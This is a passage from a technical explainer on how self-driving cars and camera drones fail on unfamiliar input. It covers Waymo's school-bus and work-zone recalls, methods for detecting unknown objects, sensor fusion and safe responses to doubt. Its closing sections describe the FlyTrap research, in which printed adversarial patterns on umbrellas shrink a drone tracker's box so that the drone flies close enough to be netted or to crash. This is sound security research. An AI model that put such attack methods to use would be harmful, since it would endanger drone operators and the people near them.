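The filings and the NTSB's account suggest that perception was often not the main problem in these cases, although most of them look like perception failures to a bystander.

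| Case | What the car did first | Likely source of the error |
|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Slowed or stopped | Prediction, combined with a planning rule |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Stopped and asked for help | Remote worker, after the software was unsure |
| Flooded road, April 2026 | Detected water and slowed | Planning |
| Phoenix work zones, April 2026 | Drove past closure signs | Recognition of the signs |
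| Bay Area work zones, May 2026 | Drove between cones | Recognition, priorities or both |
| Hand signals from an officer | Obeyed, then lost sight of the officer | Probably memory of the instruction |

An engineer who has the car's recordings can test such explanations by replaying the sensor data through the same software and correcting the output of one stage at a time. If the car still drives past the school bus when the list of objects is correct, detection errors alone did not cause the failure. If it waits once the predicted path of the bus is also correct, prediction errors contributed.

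More than one correction may prevent the same error. In the school-bus case, either restoring the old predictions or changing the rule about priority vehicles would probably have kept the cars waiting. Calling the predictions or the rule "the cause" is partly a choice about which is easier or safer to repair.

Like any open-loop test, replay can't show how the scene would change once the corrected software behaves differently, so the engineer then needs a simulation. The method also requires separate stages to correct, which some end-to-end models lack.

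Normally, only the company can run this analysis. The NTSB can investigate in depth, but its recommendations are not binding, and Koopman expects its final report on the school buses to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's recall reports on the buses, the flood and the construction zones all leave the cause field blank, so the only explanation is in the description of the defect. In its separate investigation of Tesla in fog and glare, NHTSA had to request the relevant details one by one.

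### Incidents that nobody counts

Public data are not enough to calculate the failure rate of autonomous vehicles around school buses. They include only a partial count of the failures and no count of the encounters in which a failure could have happened.

NHTSA estimated in October 2025 that Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week. At that rate, they drove roughly 18 million miles in the nine weeks before the repair was complete. Waymo linked 12 citations in that period to the defect. The citation rate would be about 0.07% of encounters if the cars met a stopped school bus every 1,000 miles, or about 0.7% if they met one every 10,000 miles. Mileage alone is not enough to tell which is closer, because most miles include no school bus.

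The incident counts also differ. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025), an NHTSA official, refers to 19 incidents that the Austin school district had documented by 24 November. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) adds six in Atlanta and says that in one Austin case a car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing. Bot Mutiny found only eight Austin citations in the November filing. Some of these differences arise because not every documented violation leads to a citation, and Waymo counted only citations that it linked to one defect.

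Austin probably stands out because of its cameras. As Koopman points out, its buses record vehicles that pass them, whereas Atlanta relied on people who happened to see a violation. More reports from Austin therefore do not mean that the cars drove worse there. A city without cameras or attentive witnesses could have a similar number of violations and report none.

Koopman estimates that Waymo's violation rate around school buses was perhaps ten times that of human drivers, but the post does not show the calculation, which would require the number of encounters for both groups. Humans break this rule too, as when five other vehicles passed the bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often people do so before it decided on the recall, but the company did not include those figures in its report.

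Koopman argues that a person with dozens of such violations would probably have lost their licence. This comparison is harsh on Waymo's fleet, which drives two million miles a week, roughly as much as 8,000 American drivers. But Koopman also reports that only 2% of drivers caught by Austin's cameras offend again, whereas a fault in Waymo's software remains in every car until the company fixes it.

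### Rare failures and overall crash rates

Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports Waymo's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. The recalls don't necessarily contradict these figures, because a recall addresses a specific defect, while the figures compare crash rates.

The school-bus incidents in the December recall caused no collisions, so they added nothing to the crash rate. Even a rare failure that does injure people can barely change that rate. If human drivers would have had 100 injury crashes over some distance and Waymo's cars had 18, Waymo's rate would be 82% lower. With one more injury crash, in which a car hit a child at a school bus, where the law gives children special protection, it would still be 81% lower.

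Incident reports reveal specific faults that averages hide, but a long list of them does not show that a robotaxi is more dangerous than the drivers it replaces. A commenter on Koopman's post asked whether a car that is much safer overall is worth accepting if it is worse in a few rare situations.

Regulators and companies can sometimes avoid that trade by limiting one kind of driving while the rest continues. California barred driverless Waymos from freeways but let them keep driving on ordinary streets. Potter reports that before the cars return to freeways, the state wants evidence that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Austin's school district had asked for a narrower limit that would keep Waymos off the road when buses usually pick up and drop off children, but according to Koopman, Waymo refused.

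## How systems are made to notice or withstand unfamiliar input

A detector trained on a fixed list of classes has no correct label for an object outside that list, such as a sofa lying on a motorway. It may label the sofa as a car, or give every label such a low score that the software discards the detection. Engineers add monitors that flag unfamiliar input, and they try to make the driving system itself work better when such input appears.

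### Objects that belong to no class

In *CODA*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2022) searched three large driving datasets for objects that could block a car's path and that ordinary detectors would struggle to recognise. They collected 1,500 scenes with 5,937 such objects in 34 classes, including dogs, pushchairs and traffic cones. One dataset contributed 1,057 of these scenes, out of about a million.

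The best standard detector tested on CODA had an average recall, a measure of how many of the objects it found, of only 12.8%. This is partly because the team built the largest part of CODA by first using software to remove objects that an existing detector recognised, so the dataset over-represents objects that detectors miss. Most of the objects are cones and barriers, so the overall score is a weak guide to how well a detector finds dogs. The result is from 2022 and does not describe current detectors.

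### Signs of doubt in the network's output

For each class, a classifier calculates a raw number called a logit, which is higher when the evidence for that class is stronger. The softmax function converts the logits *f*₁ to *f*ₖ into scores that add up to 1:

softmax score of class *i* = e^*f*ᵢ / (e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + … + e^*f*ₖ)

*A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) proposed a simple test based on the network's highest class score, which tends to be higher for correctly classified inputs than for misclassified or unfamiliar ones.

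Softmax has a weakness in that it depends only on the differences between logits. If a network gives a real car logits of 10 for "car", 4 for "pedestrian" and 3 for "cyclist", the softmax score for "car" is 0.997. A sofa with logits of 6, 0 and −1 for the same classes gets the same score, although the evidence for every class is weaker.

The energy score keeps the overall level of the logits:

energy = −log(e^*f*₁ + e^*f*₂ + … + e^*f*ₖ)

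The car now has an energy of −10.0 and the sofa −6.0, and the higher value marks the less familiar object. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a network trained on ten kinds of object. The network's largest softmax score was 1.0 for a familiar picture and 0.99 for an unfamiliar one, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

In tests on six sets of unfamiliar images, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted 51% of unfamiliar ones with the softmax score and 33% with the energy score. For a network trained on 100 classes, the improvement was smaller, from 80% to 74%. Neither score requires retraining the network, but both can use only the information it has learned to extract.

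### Distance from familiar examples

A network also produces a feature vector for each part of an image, a list of numbers that describes what it contains. Similar things usually have similar vectors, so a vector far from all those seen in training suggests something new. PixOOD, an existing method that de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues (2026) speed up in *Towards Real-Time PixOOD*, uses this idea:

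1. A vision foundation model divides the image into small patches, 14 × 14 pixels in one version, and calculates a feature vector for each.
2. For each of 19 known classes, the software measures the distance from the new vector to the nearest of 1,000 typical vectors stored during training.
3. It combines this distance with the logit for that class and works out how typical the pair would be of a genuine example.
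4. It flags the patch if it fits none of the classes well.

anomaly score = 1 − fit with the best-matching known class

A fit of 0.02 means that only 2% of the training patches in that class were at least as atypical as this one, which gives an anomaly score of 0.98. The method needs no examples of strange objects, but an unfamiliar wall or tree can score as highly as an obstacle on the road.

### Finding an obstacle without naming it

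A car has to avoid a solid object in its lane whatever the object is. Lidar can find many such objects by their geometry alone. To search for candidates, the CODA team removed the lidar points on the ground and grouped the rest into objects.

The grouping rule compares neighbouring laser beams. If the beams are an angle *α* apart and hit something at distances *d*₁ (the longer) and *d*₂, the software calculates the angle *θ* between the longer beam and the line joining the two points:

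tan *θ* = *d*₂ sin *α* / (*d*₁ − *d*₂ cos *α*)

With beams 0.2 degrees apart, points at 20 and 20.1 metres give an angle of 35 degrees, while points at 20 and 25 metres give less than 1 degree. With a threshold of 10 degrees, the software would assign the first pair to one object and the second pair to two different objects.

Removing the ground points from a set of 3D points and clustering the rest works for a sofa as well as a car, and a photograph on a flat road produces no separate object. But removing the ground points also removes very low objects, and a pothole never appears as a cluster. A plastic bag can produce a cluster much like that of a rock.

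*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (Yan and Elger, 2026) describes a way to find unfamiliar obstacles in camera images. A network labels the road, and the software fills in the outline of the labelled area and treats any gap inside it as a possible obstacle. CLIP then compares the gap with written descriptions of 19 familiar classes. If CLIP is more than 80% confident of a match, the software treats the object as normal. This prevents alarms for ordinary cars and pedestrians, but could also prevent one for an overturned car.

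### How well the monitors work

Researchers usually score these methods pixel by pixel. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen pixel of an unknown object gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal pixel. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. The false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95) is the share of normal pixels that a monitor flags when its threshold is low enough to flag 95% of the unknown ones. Liu and colleagues instead set the threshold to accept 95% of familiar inputs, so their FPR95 figures are not comparable with those from road benchmarks.

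Even a low FPR95 can mean many false alarms, because unknown objects cover little of the image. In an image of two million pixels with an object covering 2,000, a detector with an FPR95 of 2% correctly flags 1,900 pixels and wrongly flags about 40,000. Average precision reflects this imbalance better than AUROC.

SegmentMeIfYouCan is a widely used benchmark with two parts. One has varied unknown objects, often large, and the other has small obstacles on the road. The table shows results that Yan and Elger report for its validation images.

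| Method | Varied objects: average precision | Varied objects: FPR95 | Small obstacles: average precision | Small obstacles: FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax score | 40.4 | 60.2% | 43.4 | 3.8% |
| Mahalanobis distance, an older feature-distance method | 22.5 | 86.4% | 25.9 | 26.1% |
| PEBAL, energy with extra training on unknown objects | 53.1 | 36.7% | 10.5 | 7.9% |
| RPL+CoroCL, features with similar extra training | 88.6 | 7.2% | 96.9 | 0.1% |
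| Gaps in the road, checked by CLIP | 92.8 | 2.9% | 93.2 | 0.4% |

Newer methods are clearly better, but the validation sets contain only 10 and 30 images, so small differences between the best methods mean little.

Good pixel scores also do not guarantee that a monitor finds whole objects. In *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (He, Tang and colleagues, 2026), the VL-Anomaly method reached a pixel-level AUROC of 99.7% on both parts of the benchmark, but its F1 scores for whole objects were only 48.7% and 70.1%. F1 combines misses and false alarms, so a monitor that finds five of ten objects and raises five false alarms scores 50%. The pixel scores probably come from the small validation sets and the object scores from the larger test sets, which may account for part of the gap.

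Unfamiliar conditions seem easier to notice than unfamiliar objects. *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* (2025) treats the two separately and reports an AUROC above 99% in almost all its tests of detecting unfamiliar conditions. Fog changes the whole image, while a lost tyre may change a few hundred pixels. However, a system can recognise fog and still fail to detect the objects behind it.

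### When the monitor looks beyond the road

Many road benchmarks ignore everything outside the road and pavement. This greatly affects scores on LostAndFound, a dataset of small objects placed on roads. With only the road area counted, the PixOOD version tested by de Martino and colleagues had an average precision of 87.5% and an FPR95 (the share of normal pixels wrongly flagged when 95% of obstacle pixels are caught) of 1.8%. On the full image, average precision fell to 0.2% and FPR95 rose to 70.5%. At that rate, PixOOD would flag about 1.5 million of the image's 2.1 million pixels.

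A car could ignore alarms about objects off the road, but it would then depend on locating the road precisely. It would also miss the warning about a strange object at the roadside that is about to move into its path.

Faster processing can also reduce accuracy. De Martino and colleagues raised PixOOD's speed on an embedded computer from about 4 to 75 frames a second, above their target of 25. That speed is for images 640 pixels wide, but the LostAndFound accuracy is for images 2,048 pixels wide. An obstacle 40 pixels wide in the larger image is 12.5 pixels wide in the smaller one, less than the width of one patch. Shrinking railway images from 1,792 to 640 pixels lowered average precision from 43.6% to 39.5% with one foundation model and from 56.8% to 10.6% with another.

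The 2025 survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* includes a newer dataset, Spotting the Unexpected, that extends the task to three dimensions. This is closer to what a planner needs, because flagged pixels alone don't show how far away an object is.

### The cost of false alarms

Even a low error rate can produce frequent false alarms. A monitor that checks 10 frames a second and wrongly flags 0.1% of them raises 36 false alarms an hour, or one every 100 seconds on average.

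The usual remedy is to wait until several frames in a row agree. This removes fewer false alarms than it would if errors were independent, because a bush that looks strange in one frame usually looks strange in the next. With independent errors, requiring two frames would reduce 36 false alarms an hour to one every 28 hours, and requiring three would nearly eliminate them. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* (2025) argues for processing video because real obstacles, like these errors, tend to reappear in the following frames.

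If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing into the next frame, it lasts ten frames on average, so the 36 wrong frames an hour form about 3.6 separate episodes.

| Frames required in a row | False alarms per hour, independent errors | False alarms per hour, 90% persistence | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 3.6 | none |
| 2 | 0.036 | 3.2 | 0.1 s |
| 3 | 0.00004 | 2.9 | 0.2 s |
| 10 | almost none | 1.4 | 0.9 s |

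Requiring ten frames in a row still leaves more than one false alarm an hour, and a car at 30 metres per second travels 27 metres during the added delay. The rule also makes misses more likely. If the monitor flags a real obstacle in 80% of frames, each independently of the others, it flags all three frames in a given run of three only 51% of the time.

Joshi, Koda and Phadke (2025), in *Sequence-Preserving Dual-FoV Defense for Traffic Sign and Light Recognition in Autonomous Vehicles*, combine voting across frames with an alarm for uncertain predictions and two other defences. The four defences together reduced the success rate of attacks on sign and light recognition from 37.4% to 18.2%. This combined figure does not show how much the voting contributed.

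### Lidar, radar and thermal cameras

A second camera of the same kind often fails in the same conditions as the first, but a sensor that uses a different physical principle is more likely to keep working.

Lidar supplies its own light, so it does not need street lighting. In the nuScenes-C results described earlier, the lidar detector scored about ten times as high as the camera detector in artificial snow. The two detectors also differ in design, so the gap does not measure the benefit of lidar alone. Fog also weakens lidar, because droplets scatter laser light.

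Radar waves are much longer than light waves and pass through fog and dust more easily. Radar also measures how fast an object is approaching from the change in frequency of the returning wave:

frequency change = 2 × closing speed × transmitted frequency / speed of light

At 77 gigahertz, a common frequency for car radar, a closing speed of 30 metres per second changes the frequency of the echo by about 15,400 hertz. Radar needs only a single measurement to measure this speed, whereas a camera tracker needs several frames. But radar is poor at showing an object's outline, and sideways movement barely changes the echo's frequency. The woman in the opening example walks at 1.4 metres per second, but when she is 35 metres ahead and 3.5 metres to the side, her speed along the radar beam is only 0.14 metres per second.

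A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off, so it can show a person in complete darkness, and the colour of clothing or a printed pattern has little effect on the image. The person stands out less when the road is about as warm as they are, and the markings on a painted sign do not show up when the whole sign is at the same temperature.

### When fusion passes on a camera's error

The benefit of using several sensors depends on how the software combines their readings, a step called fusion. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 5% of obstacles, independently. If the car reacts when either sensor detects something, it misses only 0.25% of obstacles, but it also reacts to the false alarms of both sensors. If it reacts only when both detect the same thing, it avoids most false alarms but misses nearly 10% of obstacles. A projected image of a pedestrian can stop a car that follows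 the first rule. Under the second rule, if glare blinds the camera, the car can ignore an obstacle that the lidar correctly detected.

The search software behind CODA illustrates the second problem. After grouping the lidar points, it deletes any object that largely overlaps with what a camera network labels as background, including vegetation, poles and buildings. This rule is sensible for finding unusual objects in a million scenes, but in a moving car it could delete a fallen tree that the lidar had measured correctly, because the camera network would correctly label the tree as vegetation.

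Training sensors together does not remove the risk. TransFuser++, which has lidar, still failed to react to the wall in Fail2Drive.

### The case for cameras alone

*DriveFlow* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes camera-based detection as cheaper than lidar but less robust. The lower cost also has a safety benefit, because a company can put cameras on every car it sells and collect more rare cases. If a certain costume appears once in a million kilometres, three million cars each driving 30 kilometres a day would encounter it 90 times a day. Waymo's fleet, at its 2025 pace of two million miles a week, would encounter it about three times a week. The larger fleet benefits only if its software recognises these encounters and uploads them.

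Cameras also provide the colours, lettering and fine detail that driving requires, and a camera-only system never has to resolve conflicts between sensors. Better software can recover some of what a missing sensor would provide. For example, the Cybertruck that stopped for the painted wall had no lidar. Extra sensors would not have prevented some of Waymo's failures, because its cars had already slowed or stopped for school buses and floodwater before making the wrong decision.

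The main objection to relying on cameras alone is that all the cameras on a car can fail together. Eight cameras in fog all lose contrast, and better software cannot restore detail that never reached the sensor. NHTSA's investigation of Tesla concerns these conditions. They make up a small part of all driving, so an average score can hide most of the benefit of adding another type of sensor.

The argument for using only cameras is therefore strongest when a car can consistently recognise that its cameras have become unreliable and slow down in time. Tesla's system failed to do this in the crashes that NHTSA examined.

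### Training on rare and generated scenes

Developers can use an image generator to make existing photographs look snowy and reuse their labels, rather than wait for snow. This works only if the generator leaves the labelled objects where they are. DriveFlow, proposed by Lin and colleagues, keeps the fine detail inside each object's box close to the original while changing the broad colours and brightness of the background. It takes about 5 seconds per image, compared with 177 for an earlier method.

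The researchers trained a camera detector called MonoGround on original and repainted images together. They tested it on a version of KITTI-C with 13 artificial corruptions, each at its mildest level.

| Training images | Average precision for cars |
|---|---|
| Original only | 26.4 |
| Plus snow from ControlNet, a general image generator | 10.3 |
| Plus snow from FlowEdit, a general image editor | 23.9 |
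| Plus snow from DriveFlow | 39.8 |
| Plus six conditions from DriveFlow | 42.3 |

The general tools made the detector worse, probably because they moved or erased cars while the labels stayed the same. DriveFlow's snow images also helped the detector in other conditions, raising its score in artificial fog from 14.2 to 41.2.

The gains on real images were much smaller. The team trained another detector, BEVDet4D, without rainy scenes and tested it on real rain and night driving. Adding DriveFlow's snow to the training data raised the score from 32.4 to 33.7 in rain and from 19.4 to 22.0 at night. DriveFlow also changes only the surroundings, not the objects, so it cannot train a detector to handle an unfamiliar costume.

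Developers can instead paste unrelated objects into street scenes and train the network to treat them as unknown. Yan and Elger compared a method trained this way, RPL+CoroCL, with their own, which was not, on another benchmark, Fishyscapes. On images with pasted objects, RPL+CoroCL reached an average precision of 92.5%, against 65.4% for their method. On photographs of real obstacles, their method did better, with 75.0% against 70.6%. Training on pasted objects may therefore partly teach a network to detect pasted objects rather than unknown objects in general.

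### Adaptation during use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to the images it receives while it is operating, without labels. A simple form updates the average and spread that the network uses to standardise its internal values:

standardised value = (value − average) / spread

Suppose that in clear weather values average 0.5 with a spread of 0.2. In fog, a car has a value of 0.62 and the background 0.72. With the clear-weather settings, their standardised values differ by only 0.5. If the network updates its settings to an average of 0.7 and a spread of 0.05, the difference grows to 2.0, about the size the later parts of the network were trained on.

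Adaptation helps when a change affects the whole image. It offers little protection against a single unusual object, such as a strangely dressed person, because one object barely changes the average. It also amplifies noise, and Lin and colleagues point out that it needs extra computing power while the car is driving.

More ambitious methods let the model train on its own predictions. If it mistakes patches of fog for parked lorries, training on that mistake can reinforce it. Adaptation also complicates safety testing, because the software on the road is no longer exactly the version that passed the tests. Keeping a model frozen, as with the foundation model in navdream, avoids that problem but depends on its original training being broad enough.

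### Vision-language models for rare cases

Vision-language models have learned from a far wider range of images than driving datasets contain, so they may recognise a mattress or a horse without specific training. Developers can use them offline to search for useful training images. *VLM-C4L* (2025) used such models to select 1,202 images with glare and 2,509 with fog from CODA data for further training. Such a search will probably miss cases that the model does not recognise.

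Using these models to drive is harder. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 3,181 pairs of street scenes. Each pair has a real photograph and a copy edited to add a hazard, such as a collapsed road surface or a pedestrian emerging from behind an obstacle. For each edited scene, the researchers marked the area the car should avoid and checked whether the car's planned path entered that area.

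All seven planners failed in most scenes, from 78% to 92% of them. The four built on vision-language models failed in 79% to 83% of scenes, no better than ST-P3, a 2022 planner without such a model, which failed in 78%. Most planners changed their paths after the edit, by an average of 1.3 to 2.2 metres, but the one with the largest average change still entered the hazard in 79% of scenes.

The test is open-loop and checks one planned path per scene. A real car replans many times a second, so it might have changed some of these paths before a collision. The failure rates are still too high to dismiss as an effect of the test.

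Luo and colleagues also tested a reminder, in which one vision-language model noted whether there was a hazard, what kind it was and what to do about it before a second model chose one of five responses. With the reminder, the second model's accuracy rose from 52% to 71%, and the share of hazardous scenes in which it was not cautious enough fell from 46% to 29%. The researchers do not report how often it became too cautious. The first model also had a list of the benchmark's hazard types, and a car would have no such list for an entirely new hazard.

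Speed is another limit. VL-Anomaly, by He and colleagues, uses CLIP only as a helper and processes 6.7 frames a second on a desktop graphics card. A car on the motorway travels 4.5 metres while it processes one frame. Larger models are therefore better suited to giving advice when the vehicle is slow or stationary, while a faster system handles emergency braking. Larger models can also follow misleading signs, as the CHAI experiments showed.

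### What the car does when it is in doubt

An alarm helps only if it leads to a suitable response. Braking makes sense when the chance that the danger is real exceeds:

cost of a needless response / (cost of a needless response + cost of failing to respond)

If a collision is rated at 1,000 units of harm and easing off the accelerator at 1, the car should slow gently once the probability of a collision reaches 0.1%. If needless emergency braking is rated at 50, because the car behind may hit this one, the threshold for braking hard is 4.8%. The car can therefore respond more strongly as the evidence of danger grows. However, this calculation requires actual probabilities, and confidence and anomaly scores are not necessarily probabilities.

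**Slowing down** shortens the stopping distance and gives the cameras more time to detect obstacles. On dry asphalt, reducing speed from 108 to 72 km/h cuts the stopping distance from 92 to 48 metres. The same calculation gives a safe speed for poor visibility. A car that can detect obstacles only 35 metres ahead should drive no faster than 59 km/h on a dry road, or 39 km/h on a wet one.

Stopping is right when something solid may be blocking the way, but a stationary car in a fast lane is itself a hazard. The SAE standard uses the term "minimal risk condition" for a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. Reaching a hard shoulder is usually safer than stopping in the lane, but the car needs enough working sensors to get there, so designers have to plan the manoeuvre to work even when some sensors are impaired.

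**Asking a remote worker** can help once the car has stopped and can wait for an answer. The worker usually depends on the same cameras, so an image ruined by glare may be no clearer to a person. The worker can also give a wrong answer, as happened with the Waymo in Austin that drove past a school bus.

Handing over to the driver is slowest at Level 3, where the driver may be doing something else. If the driver needs ten seconds to take over, a car at 30 metres per second travels 300 metres in that time. That delay may be acceptable when the car has advance warning of a fog bank. But a sofa 80 metres ahead is less than three seconds away, so the car has to start braking before the driver can respond.

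## Drones that follow the wrong thing or come too close

A camera drone that follows a person uses far less information than a self-driving car. Its movement depends mainly on the box around its target in the image. If the box jumps to somebody else, the drone follows that person instead. If the box shrinks while the target stands still, the drone may fly closer.

### How a tracker follows one target

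A car's tracker links a detector's boxes for every object in view. A following drone needs only one object, and single-target tracking can follow it without knowing what it is, so the same software works for a cyclist, a boat or a dog. The user marks the target in one frame, and the software stores that part of the image as a template. For each new frame, it then does the following:

1. It cuts out a search area around the target's last position.
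2. It compares this area with the template and proposes many boxes, each with a score for how well its contents match.
3. It keeps the box with the highest score.

Suppose the target wears a red jacket and turns sideways, so the match with the template falls to 0.71. A passer-by in a similar jacket faces the camera, as the target did in the template, and scores 0.78. The tracker moves its box to the passer-by, although it would have stayed on the target at 0.71 if nobody else had been nearby.

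*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), a security study of such drones, explains that the size of the last box determines the size of the next search area. A small area keeps distant look-alikes out of the comparison, but the tracker can't find a target that has left that area. If the box shrinks by mistake, the next search area shrinks too, which can make the mistake harder to correct.

### From colour counts to learned features

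Many trackers of the early 2000s described a target by its colour histogram, the share of its pixels that fall in each range of colours. A common measure of how well a candidate's shares *q* match the target's shares *p* is:

match = √(*p*₁*q*₁) + √(*p*₂*q*₂) + … + √(*p*ₖ*q*ₖ)

Identical histograms score 1. If the target is 60% red, 30% blue and 10% other colours, a stranger who is 50% red, 40% blue and 10% other colours scores 0.99. If the target then walks partly into shade and half of its red and blue pixels turn almost black, its own score falls to 0.87 and the tracker picks the stranger.

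A colour histogram is quick to calculate and changes little when a person bends or turns. But it doesn't record how the colours are arranged, so shuffling all the target's pixels would leave it unchanged.

Newer trackers compare features from a neural network, which also capture shape and texture. *Distractor-Aware Memory-Based Visual Object Tracking* (Videnović, Kristan and Lukežič, 2025) describes how one family, the Siamese trackers, gained speed by keeping the template from the first frame. These trackers struggled to distinguish the target from similar objects nearby, and to find it again after something hid it completely.

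Colour still matters more for this task than for detection. A red jacket does little to help a detector decide whether something is a person, but it may be the main visible difference between two people.

### How a wrong match becomes permanent

A template from the first frame goes out of date when the target turns round or takes off a jacket. Many trackers therefore update it, for example by blending in the contents of the latest box:

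new template = (1 − *a*) × old template + *a* × contents of the latest box

With *a* = 0.1, the template adapts to gradual changes within a second or so. But if the box has jumped to a stranger, the same rule replaces the target with the stranger in the template. The old template's share falls to 48% after 7 frames and to 10% after 22, which takes less than three-quarters of a second at 30 frames a second. The stranger is then the better match even when both people are in full view. The score may also rise as the template changes, so a high score doesn't mean the drone is following the right person.

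The best recent trackers store several past frames instead of one blended template. SAM2, a widely used model that marks an object's outline throughout a video, keeps the first frame and the six most recent ones. At 30 frames a second, those six cover a fifth of a second. If a tree hides the target for longer than that, only the first frame can help the model recognise it again. If the model has followed a look-alike for that long, all six recent frames show the look-alike and make the model more likely to keep following it.

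### Keeping look-alikes in memory

Researchers call a nearby object that resembles the target a distractor. For every frame, SAM2 produces three possible outlines of the target and outputs the one it rates highest. Videnović and colleagues found that the rejected outlines often give early warning of an error, because one of them covers the distractor shortly before the tracker switches to it.

Their method, DAM4SAM, uses this disagreement to choose which frames to store in memory. It draws one box around the chosen outline and a second box around both that outline and the largest part of a rejected one. If the first box has less than 70% of the second one's area, the frame probably contains a distractor. For example, if a target is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and a look-alike beside it widens the second box to 120 pixels, the first box has 42% of the second one's area.

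The method stores such a frame only while tracking is stable, that is, when the model gives its outline of the target a high confidence score and the target's size has changed little over the last ten frames. The stored frame then shows the correct target beside the look-alike, which is marked as background. Three slots hold these frames in addition to the first frame, and three others hold recent views. The method adds no frames while the target is out of sight, so a short disappearance no longer wipes out the recent memory.

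DAM4SAM needed no extra training and beat the version of SAM2 it builds on in tests on 13 benchmarks. Its memory also improved EfficientTAM, a smaller and faster tracker, by up to 11%, and EdgeTAM, designed for small devices, by 4%. The gains on small models matter most for drones, which have little power for computing.

Ordinary benchmarks contain many easy videos that nearly every modern tracker handles well, so differences in how trackers respond to look-alikes are hard to see in the average scores. To test those differences, Videnović and colleagues searched 808 existing test videos and kept 180 in which look-alikes appear in at least a third of the frames.

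All these tests are open-loop, whereas a real drone turns to keep its tracking box centred in the camera's view. After a wrong match, it may turn away from the true target and lose the chance to correct itself, so the benchmark scores could understate the effect of a brief mistake.

### How box size sets the distance

According to Xie and colleagues, most drones that follow a target judge its distance from the size of the box. The drone turns or climbs to keep the box in the middle of the image, and flies forwards or backwards to keep it the same size. The calculation uses the relationship between size and distance described in the section on misleading pictures.

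With a focal length *f* of 1,000 pixels, a person 1.8 metres tall at 12 metres is 150 pixels tall in the image (1,000 × 1.8 / 12). If the tracker reports a box half as tall, 75 pixels, the drone responds as though the person were 24 metres away and flies forwards until the box measures 150 pixels. If the tracker still reports half the true height, this happens at 6 metres, where the person is 300 pixels tall in the image.

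final distance = starting distance × reported height / true height

The error grows as the box gets shorter. A box with half the area but the same proportions is still 71% as tall, so the drone would settle at 8.5 metres.

Ordinary events can also change the height of the box. If the person sits down and the box covers 1.2 metres of real height instead of 1.8, a drone that used only this rule would move in from 12 metres to 8. It would also settle at 8 metres if the tracker switched from an adult to a child 1.2 metres tall. If a wall hid the standing person's lower half, the drone would move in to 6 metres. Better software would detect that the box's proportions had changed or that something was blocking the view.

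### The FlyTrap umbrella

FlyTrap is an attack designed to cause this error. Xie's team at the University of California, Irvine, presented it at the NDSS computer security conference in February 2026. The team printed adversarial patterns on umbrellas. When the tracked person points the umbrella at the drone, the tracker's box shrinks to a small part of the pattern and the drone flies closer.

The researchers tested four trackers. One, MixFormer, is a transformer. The other three are versions of SiamRPN, an established Siamese tracker, with different image-processing networks. They designed the patterns with full knowledge of these trackers, which is called white-box testing.

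In the first tests, the researchers added the patterns to recorded aerial videos. A frame counted as a success if the box was small enough, had a high enough score and lay entirely within the umbrella. They averaged the results over a range of size and score limits.

| Image on the umbrella | Same people and places as in the design videos | New person and new place |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph of the tracked person | 36.0% | 12.6% |
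| FlyTrap pattern | 53.6% | 34.0% |

The photograph had no computed pattern, yet it often captured the tracking box when it showed the drone's target in the right place. It did much worse when it showed someone else (last column). A poster or printed shirt might therefore capture the box too if the figure on it happened to resemble the target.

The team then tested printed umbrellas in a closed loop. For safety and easier measurement, an experimenter carried the drone instead of flying it, walking forwards until the box returned to its original size. The team used seven starting distances, from 6 to 12 metres, and chose three distance limits: 9 metres for capture with a net gun, 6 metres for an existing attack that projects light at a drone's stereo cameras, and 0.5 metres for a crash.

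| Tracker and type of pattern | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer, basic | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| MixFormer, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with AlexNet, basic | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, basic | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| SiamRPN with ResNet, progressive | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| SiamRPN with MobileNet, basic | 100% | 85.7% | 0% |

The distance formula explains the last column. A basic pattern shrinks the box by roughly the same proportion at every distance, so the drone stops partway. For the drone to come from 12 metres to half a metre, the reported height has to fall to about 4% of the true height. The progressive patterns keep lowering that percentage as the drone approaches.

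The 9-metre column is weak evidence because some runs began inside that limit. If the starting distances were spaced a metre apart, four of the seven runs met the limit before the person opened the umbrella. The half-metre results are much stronger in this respect, since every run had to cover at least 5.5 metres. But the person and place were the same as in the videos used to design the patterns, and a walking experimenter doesn't reproduce wind or a drone's momentum and built-in safety rules.

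### Three drones on sale

For a more realistic test, the researchers flew three commercial drones without knowing how their trackers worked. Each made ten flights.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | already closer | already closer | 80% |

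Only one of the umbrellas worked on these drones, but it worked on all three. None of the drones reacted in ten tests with a plain black umbrella, and another FlyTrap umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed. The cause was therefore almost certainly the pattern, rather than the umbrella hiding the body or appearing as a dark shape.

In one recorded flight, the DJI Mini 4 Pro's controller showed the box on a small part of the umbrella while the drone flew forwards at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. Its combined speed was 5.6 metres per second, fast enough to cover 6 metres in just over a second.

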